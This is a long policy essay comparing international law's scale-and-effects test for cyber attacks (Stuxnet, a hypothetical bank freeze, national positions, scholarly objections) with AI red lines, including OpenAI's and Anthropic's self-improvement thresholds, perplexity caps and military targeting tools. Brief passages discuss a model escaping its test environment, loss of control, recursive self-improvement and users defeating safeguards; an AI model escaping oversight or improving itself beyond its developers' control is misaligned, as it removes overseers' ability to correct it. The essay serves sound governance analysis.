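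Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would qualify. Under Rule 71, which covers self-defence, whether a cyber operation is an armed attack also depends on its scale and effects. The experts used "scale" to mean the quantity of the consequences and "effects" to mean their quality. For example, an operation that injures 200 people and one that injures two have the same kind of effect on different scales.

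Governments differ on what "scale" and "effects" mean. According to the African Union's common position of January 2024, scale includes the duration of the attack, the nature and location of the targets, and "the types of weapons used", while effects means the extent of the damage. On that reading, an official applying a scale and effects test still has to consider the weapon and the target.

### Stuxnet and a frozen banking system

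Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known cyber operation to have caused physical destruction. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while showing operators normal readings, and it probably wrecked about 1,000 of the centrifuges. Journalists and researchers have widely attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it.

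Suppose one state's military hackers lock the records of every bank in another country for two weeks. Nobody there can draw wages, pay by card or transfer money. The banks then recover all their data, and no equipment is damaged.

| Factor | Stuxnet | Bank freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Much equipment destroyed, no known deaths | No physical damage, but payments stop nationwide |
| Immediacy | Damage accumulated over months | Payments stop at once |
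| Directness | The code itself made centrifuges fail | The code itself stops payments, but later bankruptcies have other causes too |
| Invasiveness | Very high, since the plant's control systems were cut off from the internet | High, since banks guard their systems closely |
| Measurability | Good, since people can count broken centrifuges | Good for blocked payments, poor for the wider loss |
| Military character | Arguable | High |
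| State involvement | Probably high, but unacknowledged | Complete |
| Presumptive legality | Low, since states may not normally wreck each other's equipment | Mixed, since economic pressure is usually lawful but sabotage is not |

Stuxnet was fairly clearly a use of force. Destroying the same centrifuges with explosives would have been one, and the slow pace of the damage is not enough to change that. It is less clear whether Stuxnet was also an armed attack, and the Tallinn experts disagreed. The damage was serious but confined to one plant, and the Court's distinction between an armed attack and a frontier incident does not settle whether such damage is enough.

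If the United States took part in Stuxnet, and Stuxnet was an unlawful use of force, then under the United States' own doctrine it was also an armed attack, and Iran could have responded with necessary and proportionate force. Most other governments could call Stuxnet an unlawful use of force without accepting that Iran had that right.

The bank freeze scores higher than Stuxnet on several factors, including immediacy and military character. Yet it is less clearly a use of force, because severity matters most and the freeze does no physical harm. Schmitt and Pakkam think other states might treat a crippling operation against a nation's economy as force, even though economic sanctions are presumptively lawful. The Congressional Research Service states flatly that economic hardship does not meet the higher threshold of an armed attack. The eight factors cannot resolve this disagreement, because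 applying them requires first deciding whether stopping a country's payments counts as severe, and only states can make that decision binding.

### What 39 governments have accepted

Schmitt and Anusha Pakkam, then a cadet at the US military academy, examined 39 national positions published up to early 2024, plus those of NATO and the African Union, according to Pakkam's summary, *The Evolving Interpretation of the Use of Force in Cyber Operations* (Lieber Institute, 2024). The African Union has 55 members and NATO now has 32, although several NATO members are also among the 39.

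Every state that addressed when the ban on force applies to cyber operations looked to consequences. None objected to the scale and effects test or disputed that substantial injury or extensive physical damage can be enough for the ban to apply. Poland gave the example of permanent, significant damage to a power plant, and the United States listed a nuclear meltdown, a dam opened above a populated area and plane crashes after an attack on air traffic control.

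An effects test can apply to a dangerous act before anyone is hurt, much as a risk threshold can. Israel gives the example of an attacker who reprograms another country's railway controls in a way "expected to cause a collision between trains". Australia counts the indirect consequences that an attacker intended or could reasonably expect.

Several positions also allow lawyers to add up the consequences of related operations. France and Singapore accept that a series of smaller cyberattacks can together amount to an armed attack if one attacker, or several acting in concert, carried them out. NATO's leaders took a similar view of "cumulative" activities in 2023. Adding up consequences avoids a weakness of California's SB 53, which counts only the deaths and damage from a single incident.

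Governments agree much less on how to weigh the consequences. NATO, France, Norway, Denmark and the United States all endorse lists of factors, but governments pick different factors and add their own, and Schmitt and Pakkam conclude that there is no agreed method. Germany includes how well organised and coordinated an operation is. The United States includes the attacker's intent, but acknowledges that it may be hard to discern. Denmark observed in its paper that few states had publicly endorsed the Tallinn factors, and the Dutch government stressed that they are not binding criteria.

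This is impressive support for the general idea, with some reservations. Schmitt invented the factors, directed the manual that popularised them, and co-wrote the study that finds states adopting them. The quotations support the finding, but a less involved author might have given more weight to the many governments that have published nothing. Accepting a test in the abstract is also easier than using it to accuse another state. Brazil noted in 2021 that, on the general understanding, no state had ever claimed that a cyberattack broke the ban on force.

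### Harm that breaks nothing

National positions differ most on operations that do no physical damage. France, Norway, the Netherlands and Singapore all go further than most governments, but in different ways.

| State | Use of force without physical damage | Armed attack without physical damage |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Possible, depending on factors such as the intruder's reach and the target | Yes, if economic damage is considerable |
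| Norway (2021) | Possible, including through sabotage of banks that causes widespread economic effects | Apparently possible, if an operation disables critical infrastructure or state functions |
| Netherlands (2019) | Cannot be ruled out if the financial or economic impact is very serious | No international consensus |
| Singapore (2021) | Follows from its position on armed attack | Possible in limited circumstances, such as a long outage of critical infrastructure |

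France takes the boldest position of the states in the study. Its Ministry of the Armies would classify a cyberattack as an armed attack if it caused "substantial loss of life or considerable physical ...", and no other state in the study says unambiguously that economic harm alone can be enough. The ministry also suggests that breaking into military systems to weaken French defences could be a use of force, as could financing or training people to carry out cyberattacks against France. Its position on financing goes further than the Nicaragua judgment, in which the Court held that funding guerrillas was not a use of force.

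Norway is more specific than France about the lower threshold. Its examples are the use of crypto viruses against a financial system and the destruction of Covid-19 vaccine stocks. Its wording on armed attack covers operations that "severely" damage or disable infrastructure, which could include disabling a system without damaging it, but its only example of an armed attack is an air crash.

The Dutch government is more tentative. It notes the traditional view that purely economic pressure is not force, but does not rule out an exception for cyber operations. It also reports that states have not agreed on whether a cyber operation with very serious consequences but no deaths or physical damage counts as an armed attack.

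Singapore is more concerned with essential services than with money, and gives the example of a targeted operation that causes a "sustained and long-term outage" of its critical infrastructure. Such an outage could disable a small, densely connected country as much as a bombardment could.

These positions lead to different legal advice on the two-week bank freeze. A Norwegian lawyer could call it a use of force with some confidence. A Dutch lawyer could argue the same, but would have little support for calling it an armed attack. A French lawyer could call it an armed attack if the losses were large enough. However, France also warns that a use of force may fall short of an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible, and the banks did recover their data. In Singapore, the answer would depend on whether two weeks counts as long-term.

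Other governments are still undecided. Ireland accepts that significantly impairing critical infrastructure can be force even without physical damage. Italy calls the question controversial but sees a case for counting loss of function, because societies now depend so heavily on computers that an attacker can interrupt essential services without breaking anything. This is the best argument for widening the test. If a blackout caused by a computer virus would kill as many patients and halt a country for as long as one caused by a missile, it seems arbitrary to require physical damage.

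Finland is wary of widening the definition of armed attack too far. Its government thinks the collapse of a financial system deserves further consideration, but it points out that the UN Charter's purpose is to prevent armed conflict from escalating. Adding a kind of harm to the definition protects more victims, but it also gives more governments a legal basis for answering a cyber operation with military force. That may be why states have been more willing to widen the definition of an unlawful use of force than the definition of an armed attack, which is the threshold for military self-defence.

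## Lawyers' objections to scale and effects and what carries over to AI

In *You can't cyber in here, this is the War Room!*, Tobias Kliem takes Finland's worry about escalation to a more radical conclusion: lawyers should not use the effects of a cyberattack to decide whether it is a use of force or an armed attack. Kliem was writing around the time of the Tallinn Manual's 2017 edition, when most scholars in the field had already accepted the effects approach. States can still treat cyberattacks as crimes or as unlawful intervention in another country's affairs, neither of which permits a military response.

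### Sanctions and spying

Kliem's main legal objection is that the manual is inconsistent. Its first edition treats a cyberattack that kills people as a use of force, but never treats economic coercion as one. Yet an export ban on food or medicine can also kill people, and it often hits the poorest hardest, while a cyberattack might crash a single military aircraft. If effects decide what counts as force, deadly sanctions should count too. Most governments and scholars have rejected that idea ever since the UN's founders turned down Brazil's proposal, although writers from developing countries have tended to support it.

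Two defenders of the effects approach have tried to explain the difference. Yoram Dinstein, a leading writer on the law of war, says that force requires violence. Kliem answers that "violence" is as hard to define as "force", and that cutting off life-saving medicine is arguably more violent than disabling a weapon from a distance. Marco Roscini says that sanctions use the economy as a means of pressure, while a cyberattack on a stock exchange makes the economy its target, as a bomb would. Kliem replies that even a bomb on a stock exchange would do most of its harm by stopping trade, which is much how sanctions work.

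Kliem is right that a pure effects test cannot exclude sanctions, but governments don't apply a pure one. They compare a cyber operation with physical operations that already count as force, and one of Schmitt's factors, presumptive legality, helps exclude ordinary economic pressure. The legal scholar Jason Barkham attacked that factor in 2001. According to Kostadinov (2013), in *Fitting cyber attacks to jus ad bellum*, Barkham called the method backwards because a lawyer has to ask whether an act is legitimate to find out whether it is legitimate. The reasoning is a little less circular than that, because the lawyer asks whether acts of this kind are normally lawful and then judges the particular act. Still, the factor protects sanctions, whatever harm they do, because states want to keep using them.

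Kliem makes a similar argument about espionage and sabotage. States have always spied on one another, and international law largely does not address it. Even when agents kill, the method affects how states classify the act. They would treat a drone strike on someone abroad as a use of force, but a covert stabbing as a breach of human rights law and of the rule against intervention, although both kill the victim.

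On this view, Stuxnet was sabotage too minor to be a use of force. Kliem argues that nobody would have discussed war if a bribed Iranian employee had altered the centrifuges' speed. This is less convincing than the argument about sanctions, because Kliem accepts that sabotage can sometimes be a use of force and that lawyers disagree about whether there is a minimum level of harm. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether Stuxnet was a use of force.

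### The same attack on two countries

The harm from a cyberattack depends on the victim as well as the attacker. In 2007 Estonia relied unusually heavily on the internet, so the operations against it did more damage than they would have in most countries. Kliem points out that the same attack might be a use of force against the United States but not against Mongolia, nor against China, which can cut itself off from the internet. By contrast, lawyers treat the bombing of a city as an armed attack whether its people live in skyscrapers or wooden huts.

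A defender of the scale-and-effects test could reply that physical attacks also do different amounts of harm in different places. A missile that lands in an empty desert kills nobody. If an attack on a less connected country does little damage, there is less reason to let that country respond with force. Kliem's objection is stronger where the attacker cannot tell how dependent the victim is, because the legality of the operation then depends partly on luck.

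### Attribution and intent

Attackers can hide behind hijacked computers in other countries. The 2007 attacks on Estonia came from about a million computers in more than 100 countries, and police arrested only one person, a 22-year-old Russian living in Estonia. Even if investigators trace an attack to a country, they still have to show that its government was responsible. Under the Nicaragua judgment, that means showing the government had "effective control" over the people who acted. Police usually catch online criminals by following the money, but an attack by a state leaves no such trail. Governments can use secret intelligence instead, but outsiders cannot check it. Kliem recalls the unreliable informers whose claims helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

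Intent is just as hard to establish. Spying, theft and destruction all require access to a system, so a bungled spying operation can look like an attack. A rocket fired by accident may technically be a use of force too, but Kliem expects far more accidents with computers.

Kliem thought the FBI was too quick to blame North Korea after hackers leaked emails from Sony Pictures in 2014. That example looks weaker now, because American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the attack in 2018.

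Hines, in *Reinterpreting the Legality of Forcible Self-Defence in Response to Non-Kinetic Cyber Attacks* (2024), answers that investigators have often identified attackers with reasonable certainty, and that the difficulty of doing so is no reason to stop calling such attacks illegal. The objection also applies to military self-defence against cyberattacks under any legal test. A lawyer who classified attacks by weapon or target instead of by effects would still need to know who was responsible before advising a government to strike back.

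### Exaggerated dangers and the risk of abuse

Kliem thinks fear has driven much of the debate. The speaker of Estonia's parliament compared the 2007 attacks, which took down important websites for several days, to a nuclear explosion. The security expert Bruce Schneier instead likened them to an army that invades a country and queues at the motor vehicle office so that nobody can renew a driving licence.

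Articles about cyberwar also often describe hypothetical hackers derailing trains. Kliem observes that a hostile government could more easily send somebody to put an obstacle on the track, and that the absence of such attacks suggests governments have little desire to derail trains. Writers on cyberwar show that an attack is possible without asking whether anyone able to carry it out has a reason to, which the political scientist Erik Gartzke calls the fallacy of arguing from opportunity to outcome.

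Kliem also expected attacks like Stuxnet to remain rare because they were difficult and expensive. Stuxnet used four previously unknown software flaws, which few governments could have assembled. That reasoning is weaker now, since OpenAI's Astra found and used two unknown flaws during testing in 2026. The argument about motives is more convincing for governments, but cheaper attacks also help terrorists and criminals who already have a motive.

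Kliem worries about exaggeration because an armed attack permits the victim to respond with force. The response has to be proportionate, but it doesn't have to be another cyberattack, and one scholar suggests precision bombing of the enemy's cyber operations centres. Eric Jensen would let a victim strike back before identifying the attacker, calling attribution "a luxury unavailable in the cyber attack era". Most supporters of scale and effects do not go nearly that far. But a government that wants a war could use a vague threshold, a frightening scenario and some secret evidence to make its case, and other governments would struggle to disprove it. Kliem would prefer international bodies to spend money on auditing and improving the software that everybody depends on.

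### Judging an attack while it is under way

Barkham objected to Schmitt's method, as Kostadinov recounts, because a government may have to respond before it knows how bad an attack is. In its first minutes, an intrusion that will only copy files may look the same as one that will destroy them, and malicious code can lie dormant for months. A government that waits to see the damage may lose its best chance to trace or stop the attacker, but if it strikes back at once, it may be using force in response to a theft.

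Automating counterattacks would make them faster but not necessarily better judged. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military plane and shot it down, killing 290 people. If an attacker hijacked a hospital's network, a program that retaliated against whichever computer seemed to be attacking could disable the hospital.

Kostadinov reports two replies. Matthew Sklerov argues that an effects test does not require a government to measure every factor before it acts, because leaders sometimes have to decide with imperfect information. Matthew Waxman expects less trouble in practice than in theory, because states seldom answer small attacks with military force and leaders would struggle to win public support for a war over damage nobody could see.

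These replies are sensible, but they leave to leaders' judgement and political caution what the test was supposed to settle. A government could also rely on the harm it reasonably expects, as Israel's example of the reprogrammed railway allows. It would still be guessing how large that harm would be, but it could at least explain the guess afterwards.

### Severe harm without physical damage

Costa Rica and the African Union accept the comparison with physical attacks but doubt that it settles the hard cases. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, includes Costa Rica among a growing number of states that count harm to networks and data when it is comparable to the harm from a physical attack. That comparison helps if hackers wipe a factory's records and it has to close, as it would after a bombing, but it helps much less with the two-week bank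 freeze. In some ways the freeze resembles the bombing of every bank in the country, which would make it force, but in others it resembles a government order to close them for two weeks, which would not.

Beard, in *Legal Phantoms in Cyberspace*, sees serious dangers in relying on analogies with physical force for most events in cyberspace. Kliem would conclude that such events do not belong in the law on force. Hines argues the opposite, reasoning that if an attack that breaks nothing can do more harm than one that does, physical damage should not be required even for an armed attack.

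Hines proposes replacing the comparison with a test called "substantive necessity". The victim state would need clear and convincing evidence that a hostile act, or set of acts, has fundamentally compromised the functioning or security of infrastructure crucial to its ability to function as a state. An attack about to do so would also count. The bank freeze would probably pass this test, and the theft of Sony's emails would clearly fail it.

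Requiring clear and convincing evidence partly addresses Kliem's worry about attribution, and Hines thinks the severity threshold is high enough to prevent a flood of military responses. But the test no longer depends on effects alone, because somebody has to decide which infrastructure is crucial. SB 53 similarly combines its harm threshold with a list.

Hines and Kliem also disagree about how bad the attack on Estonia was. Hines says the attacks on Estonia and Georgia paralysed significant portions of the economy, media and government, while Kliem sees little more in Estonia than temporarily unavailable websites. If two lawyers can differ this much years after an attack, a threshold such as "fundamentally compromised" will not produce quick agreement during one.

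### Whether small attacks add up

If hackers shut down a hospital's computers for an hour every day for a year, no single outage would come close to qualifying as an armed attack, but the outages would total 365 hours. International law has no settled rule on whether the victim may treat them as combined to qualify as one.

The International Court of Justice has not settled whether separate incidents can be added together to make an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, it knew too little about Nicaragua's incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica to decide whether they amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack. In its 2003 ruling on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, it found that the incidents cited by the United States were not an armed attack "even taken cumulatively". This wording suggests that adding incidents together may be permissible, but leaves unclear when. France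 and Singapore accept the practice for coordinated cyberattacks, and Hines's "set of acts" would allow it too.

If the effects of separate attacks aren't added together, an attacker could stay below the threshold by dividing one large operation into many small ones. But adding them could let a government collect years of minor incidents, blame them all on the same enemy and present the total as an armed attack. It also makes attribution harder. If a government is 80% sure of the culprit in each of ten attacks, and the judgements are independent, the chance that it is right about all ten is only about 11%. It could leave out the doubtful cases, but then the total might fall below the threshold.

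If the series of attacks has ended, the victim would have to show that more were coming, as well as that the past ones were serious enough in total. Self-defence is meant to stop an attack or prevent the next one, and most lawyers regard armed punishment for a finished attack as illegal.

### Lawyers who have applied the test to AI

Several lawyers have applied this reasoning to AI, mostly to states that use AI in military or cyber operations. In *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, Marques (2026) argues that AI strengthens the case for judging states by effects, causation and foreseeability, because investigators may never find out why an AI system acted as it did. Marques would hold a state responsible for the predictable results of deploying an AI system without adequate testing or supervision, even if many engineers and contractors were involved.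 International law attributes the conduct of a state's armed forces and agencies to the state, even when they exceed their orders.

Buchan sets out the most detailed version. Most scholars who have written on the subject think that a state breaks the ban on force only if it meant to use force. Buchan disagrees, partly because an AI drone with faulty facial recognition could then kill the wrong person in another country without the state that sent it being responsible. Instead of intention, Buchan relies on causation, which has two parts:

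- *Factual causation*: the harm would not have happened but for what the state did.
- *Legal causation*: the link between the act and the harm is close enough to make it fair to hold the state responsible. Norway looks for directness, the United States asks whether the act "proximately" resulted in the harm, and Australia and New Zealand ask whether the harm was intended or reasonably expected.

Buchan prefers reasonable expectation because a state can apply it before an operation as well as afterwards. If a state's surveillance drone crashes into a village in a storm, the state is responsible if forecasters had predicted the storm, but not if it was a freak storm that followed a good forecast. When a state has not tested its AI system adequately, Buchan would treat almost all the resulting harm as foreseeable. Tampering by an outsider excuses the state only if the state could not reasonably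 have expected it.

Others doubt that AI changes much. Katie Johnston argues in *International Law Studies*, volume 107 (2026), that AI has no significant consequences for the armed attack threshold, since that threshold does not depend on how or why a state decided to use force. At a workshop described in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law*, some lawyers thought AI would change cyber operations in degree but not in kind, leaving existing law mostly sufficient. Others were more concerned about how quickly AI is developing and how hard it is to understand.

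Harold Koh set out the American position on cyber operations in 2012 as the State Department's legal adviser. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

Lawyers sometimes use the language of effects loosely when they discuss AI companies. In 2024 OpenAI replaced a broad ban on "military and warfare" applications with what Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) calls an "effects based" framework. But the new policy is a narrower list of prohibited uses, including weapons development and some large-scale surveillance.

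### How far the comparison with red lines goes

The comparison between this law and AI red lines is an inference. Kliem, Barkham and Hines were writing about attacks by states, and Marques and Buchan about states that deploy AI. Their arguments were not about restraining the companies that develop it, and the two kinds of rule differ in several ways:

| | Scale and effects | A typical AI red line |
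|---|---|---|
| Who is restrained | A state | A developer |
| What officials judge | One operation, or a series | A model, or the decision to release it |
| When they judge it | Usually during or after the attack | Usually before release |
| What follows | The victim may respond, in grave cases by force | The developer must add safeguards, delay or stop |
| Cost of a false alarm | Possibly a war | Usually a delayed product |

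These differences make some of the objections much weaker. An inspector who tests a model before release already knows who built it, and the developer's intentions hardly matter. A regulator can also act on weaker evidence than a general should, because mistakenly delaying a product is much easier to put right than mistakenly bombing a city. Kliem's warning about abuse would become relevant again if governments claimed a right to attack foreign data centres whenever a model crossed a red line.

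Barkham's objection is also less serious for AI, because a developer has weeks to study a model before release, while the victim of a cyberattack may have minutes. But it applies fully when a model has already escaped its test environment and nobody yet knows what it has done.

Kliem's argument about sanctions does carry over. An AI model could bankrupt a software company worth $2 billion by doing the same work more cheaply. This would hurt shareholders and employees more than many cyberattacks do, but few people would want a red line to prohibit it. A harm threshold for AI therefore can't depend only on the size of the loss. It also has to exclude lawful competition, much as the law on force excludes sanctions. SB 53 does this partly by counting only damage to property, and partly through its list of conduct.

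Gartzke's fallacy is a bigger problem for capability lists than for harm thresholds. A capability list prohibits a model because of what somebody could do with it, regardless of how likely anyone is to try. That may be justified for biological weapons, where one attempt could be catastrophic, but critics of a long list can fairly ask who would want to carry out each attack it covers.

The dependence on the victim is harder to avoid. A developer usually releases the same model in many countries. Suppose criminals could use it to cause $200 million of damage in a country whose hospitals and banks keep good backups, and $3 billion in one where they do not. (Both figures are invented.) Under a limit of $1 billion per country, the model is acceptable in the first country and unacceptable in the second. A rule based on the weakest country would let one government's neglect block releases everywhere,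 while a rule based on the average would leave the weakest countries exposed.

Defences also change after release, so a model that was within the limit in March could breach it in June even if nobody altered the model. A capability test avoids this problem, but whoever sets the threshold must still assume some level of defence.

Attributing harm to one party when several contributed to it also remains a problem, and it is probably worse for AI developers than for states. Harm from a model may involve the company that trained it, a second company that built a product on it, a user who defeated the safeguards, and a hospital that had not updated its software. International law makes a state answerable for its soldiers and agencies. A developer has no comparable relationship with a stranger who misuses its model, so a harm rule has to define when the stranger's act counts against the developer.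 The first version of New York's RAISE Act set three conditions for this.

Buchan's standard of reasonable expectation would help. Developers know that users try to defeat safeguards, so they could hardly call an ordinary jailbreak unforeseeable and could not plead ignorance if they had skipped the tests. But the standard would not solve another problem Buchan identifies. If several states each disable the same military network, none of them is a but-for cause, because the network would have failed anyway. Likewise, if terrorists get the same complete instructions from three companies' models, each company can say that the attack would have happened without it.

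SB 53 blocks part of this argument by barring companies from pointing to a competitor's chatbot. A capability threshold avoids the whole argument because each company is responsible for what its own model can do.

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions may be a closer parallel to an AI red line than scale and effects is. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Buchan, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that such reviews can help commanders understand how to use AI lawfully. Like a test before an AI model's release, the review comes before anyone is hurt, and it restrains the state that wants the weapon without giving anyone else a right to respond. However, states review their own weapons, much as AI developers now judge their own models.

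## Ambiguous wording and unlisted dangers

A badly worded red line may leave people unable to agree whether it applies to a case, or it may plainly not apply to a case that is dangerous. Capability lists and harm thresholds both have both problems, although capability lists are better known for leaving things out and harm thresholds for being vague. The lawyers' trouble with the two-week bank freeze supports the charge that harm thresholds are vague, but capability lists have also turned out to be less clear than their supporters suggest.

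### Two definitions of automated AI research

AI that takes over AI research is a good test case, because both OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025 to define it in numbers.

OpenAI's framework requires a halt to development at the Critical level of self-improvement, as it does at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Either of two signs is enough to reach the Critical level of self-improvement. The early sign is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is that AI produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, which AI might shorten to four weeks.

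The four-week figure depends on the choice of dates. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025. The two full releases were 19 weeks apart, and a fifth of that is about four weeks. A fifth of the time from the o1 preview to the o3 release is six weeks, and a fifth of the time from the full o1 release to the o3 announcement is three days.

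The online post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* complains that OpenAI defined neither a generational improvement nor "several months". It also objects that the late sign would allow about three years' worth of progress before anyone had to stop. At five times the 2024 speed, that much progress would take seven months. If "several" means three, the total would be only 15 months' worth, less than half as much.

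In 2025, Anthropic used a different unit, effective training compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A model crossed the threshold if it could cause, in one year, two years of progress at the average pace of early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that pace at about 35-fold growth a year, so two years of progress is roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35).

The two companies had the same concern, but their definitions would often lead to different conclusions. If AI tripled the speed of progress for a year, it would go well past Anthropic's threshold, but OpenAI's late sign would never appear. An inspector also could not convert one definition into the other, because nobody has said how much effective compute separates o1 from o3.

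Anthropic has since rewritten its definition, while OpenAI was still applying its 2025 framework in September 2026.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as progress | A generation of models | Effective compute of the world's most capable model | "Aggregate" AI capabilities |
| Normal speed | 2024 | Average of early 2018 to early 2024 | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI |
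| Speed that crosses the line | Five times normal, for several months | Twice normal, over a year | Twice normal, seen or expected |
| Other way to cross it | A superhuman research agent | None in this threshold | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost |

Anthropic rewrote the definition partly because it had confused readers, even though it included a number. In February 2026 the company's policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers, which would not necessarily have the same effect. Anthropic explained in April that it meant the rate of improvement.

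Anthropic's current text fixes that ambiguity but adds some new ones. Its example of doubling assumes that AI normally improves ninefold a year, through three times as much computing power used three times as efficiently, so twice that speed would be 81-fold growth a year. The 2025 definition also required doubling, but from a baseline that put the threshold at a thousandfold. Evaluators must also judge whether automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, plausibly explains a substantial part of the acceleration. This condition is sensible, since buying chips doesn't automate research, but a company that buys chips and automates research at the same time will have considerable freedom in how it explains the result.

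The replacement test is unambiguous but has a gap, because it requires that models could substitute for the *entire* research staff. A company that still needed a handful of its scientists would not meet it, though it might still meet the test of speed.

Before the rewrite, Anthropic had already found it hard to apply a lower threshold, which covered AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

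These questions are no longer remote. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) lists building an automated AI researcher as part of the first of the company's three main goals. How far such a researcher differs from a "superhuman research-scientist agent" depends almost entirely on what "superhuman" means.

### What makes self-improvement hard to define

AI researchers are divided on whether a red line for self-improvement is a good idea. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most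 severe and urgent risks from AI.

Most participants took the danger seriously but disagreed about the remedy. Even those who favoured red lines saw what Field and colleagues call the specification problem. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes what people fear but is too vague for an evaluator to measure. Evaluators can measure a benchmark score, but a model might reach that score without being dangerous, or be dangerous without reaching it. One forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk.

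One participant mentioned compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions. If an AI system helps write a better compiler and runs faster as a result, it has in a sense improved itself, and no sensible rule would forbid that. Another participant thought any near-term capability threshold might turn out to be "not that big of a deal" once a model reached it, in which case the ban would only hold back useful work.

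The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and one author alone devised the categories for the answers. The sample shouldn't be used to estimate how many AI researchers support red lines. The online critique of OpenAI's threshold illustrates the specification problem, which doesn't depend on the sample. The post proposes halting when a model can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by METR. This is much clearer than a "generational improvement". But 15 of the 25 researchers distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. A model could cross the METR line by becoming very good at long tasks that someone else had thought of, without being able to direct research.

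In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki took precision further by proposing that companies adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. The companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* as a way to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

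People would have little room to argue about whether a model had crossed a perplexity limit, but perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also thinks companies could easily game the measure and that a limit would push them to do more second-stage training.

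Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate the size of the gap using open-weight models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of capabilities rose about half as fast as they did for the best open models (52%, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov doubts we can assume, a cap on perplexity would at best halve the speed of progress. Companies could comply fully and still eventually reach whatever the cap was meant to prevent.

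The education writer Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of "saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a short commentary on the OpenAI essay. His reason was presumably that each limit stops applying once a company has shown that its safeguards are good enough.

### The Athens Roundtable

Researchers might be expected to quarrel over definitions, but people whose job is closer to writing the rules have had the same trouble. The Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and the rule of law, took place in London on 4 December 2025. One of its closed sessions brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including officials, staff of AI companies and members of national AI safety institutes. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that they arrived at seven fields for red lines:

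- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety;
- loss of control;
- CBRN threats;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure;
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation;
- human rights and justice.

The Global Call's workshops had produced six fields a few months earlier. The Athens group merged two of them and added critical infrastructure and human rights. The two groups were similar and The Future Society helped run both exercises, but their lists still differed.

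Some of the red lines discussed in London were quite clear, such as the rule that a publicly available system must not be able to generate sexual images of children. Others were much less clear. Participants wanted to bar the release of systems that can shift beliefs, or induce romantic attachment, at a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of users, but they could not settle what should count as "material" manipulation. They also recognized that it would be hard to prove a system had caused a particular psychological harm, because the effects vary from person to person and often appear late.

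Several participants feared that companies' demands for quantifiable evidence would prevent anyone from ever acting on such harms. This is a problem for both wordings, because a capability list needs a measure of persuasive ability and a harm threshold needs a count of people harmed. The suggestion from the session was to run uplift trials. A trial can show how much more persuasive somebody becomes with AI, but the participants would still have to decide how much is "material".

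Self-improvement has no natural point at which to set a limit. Companies already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit would fall somewhere on a continuum, and participants expected the choice to be contested on both technical and political grounds. One proposal avoided that choice by banning systems that update their own weights while in use, which an engineer can check. But the ban would miss a model that writes the code for its successor without changing its own weights, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions are mostly about that kind of self-improvement.

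### The military uses that company red lines leave out

Even a clear list can direct attention away from the larger danger. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht, made this criticism of AI companies' red lines on war in *Testing the Limits* (August 2026). They argue that the companies rule out extreme cases, such as fully autonomous weapons with no human involvement, while helping to build tools that find, rank and check targets for human officers.

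Those tools keep a person in the process, so the red line permits them, but that person may do very little. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. In the American war on Iran, AI tools helped to generate and prioritise targets, and American forces struck more than 13,000 of them in the first 38 days. Shoker and Dorsey doubt that anyone working at that pace can check the targets and take the precautions that the law of war requires.

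They are careful not to say how many civilians died because of AI, and nobody seems to know. Their complaint about coverage still holds, because the companies chose a red line that described a future weapon and did not cover the tools already in use.

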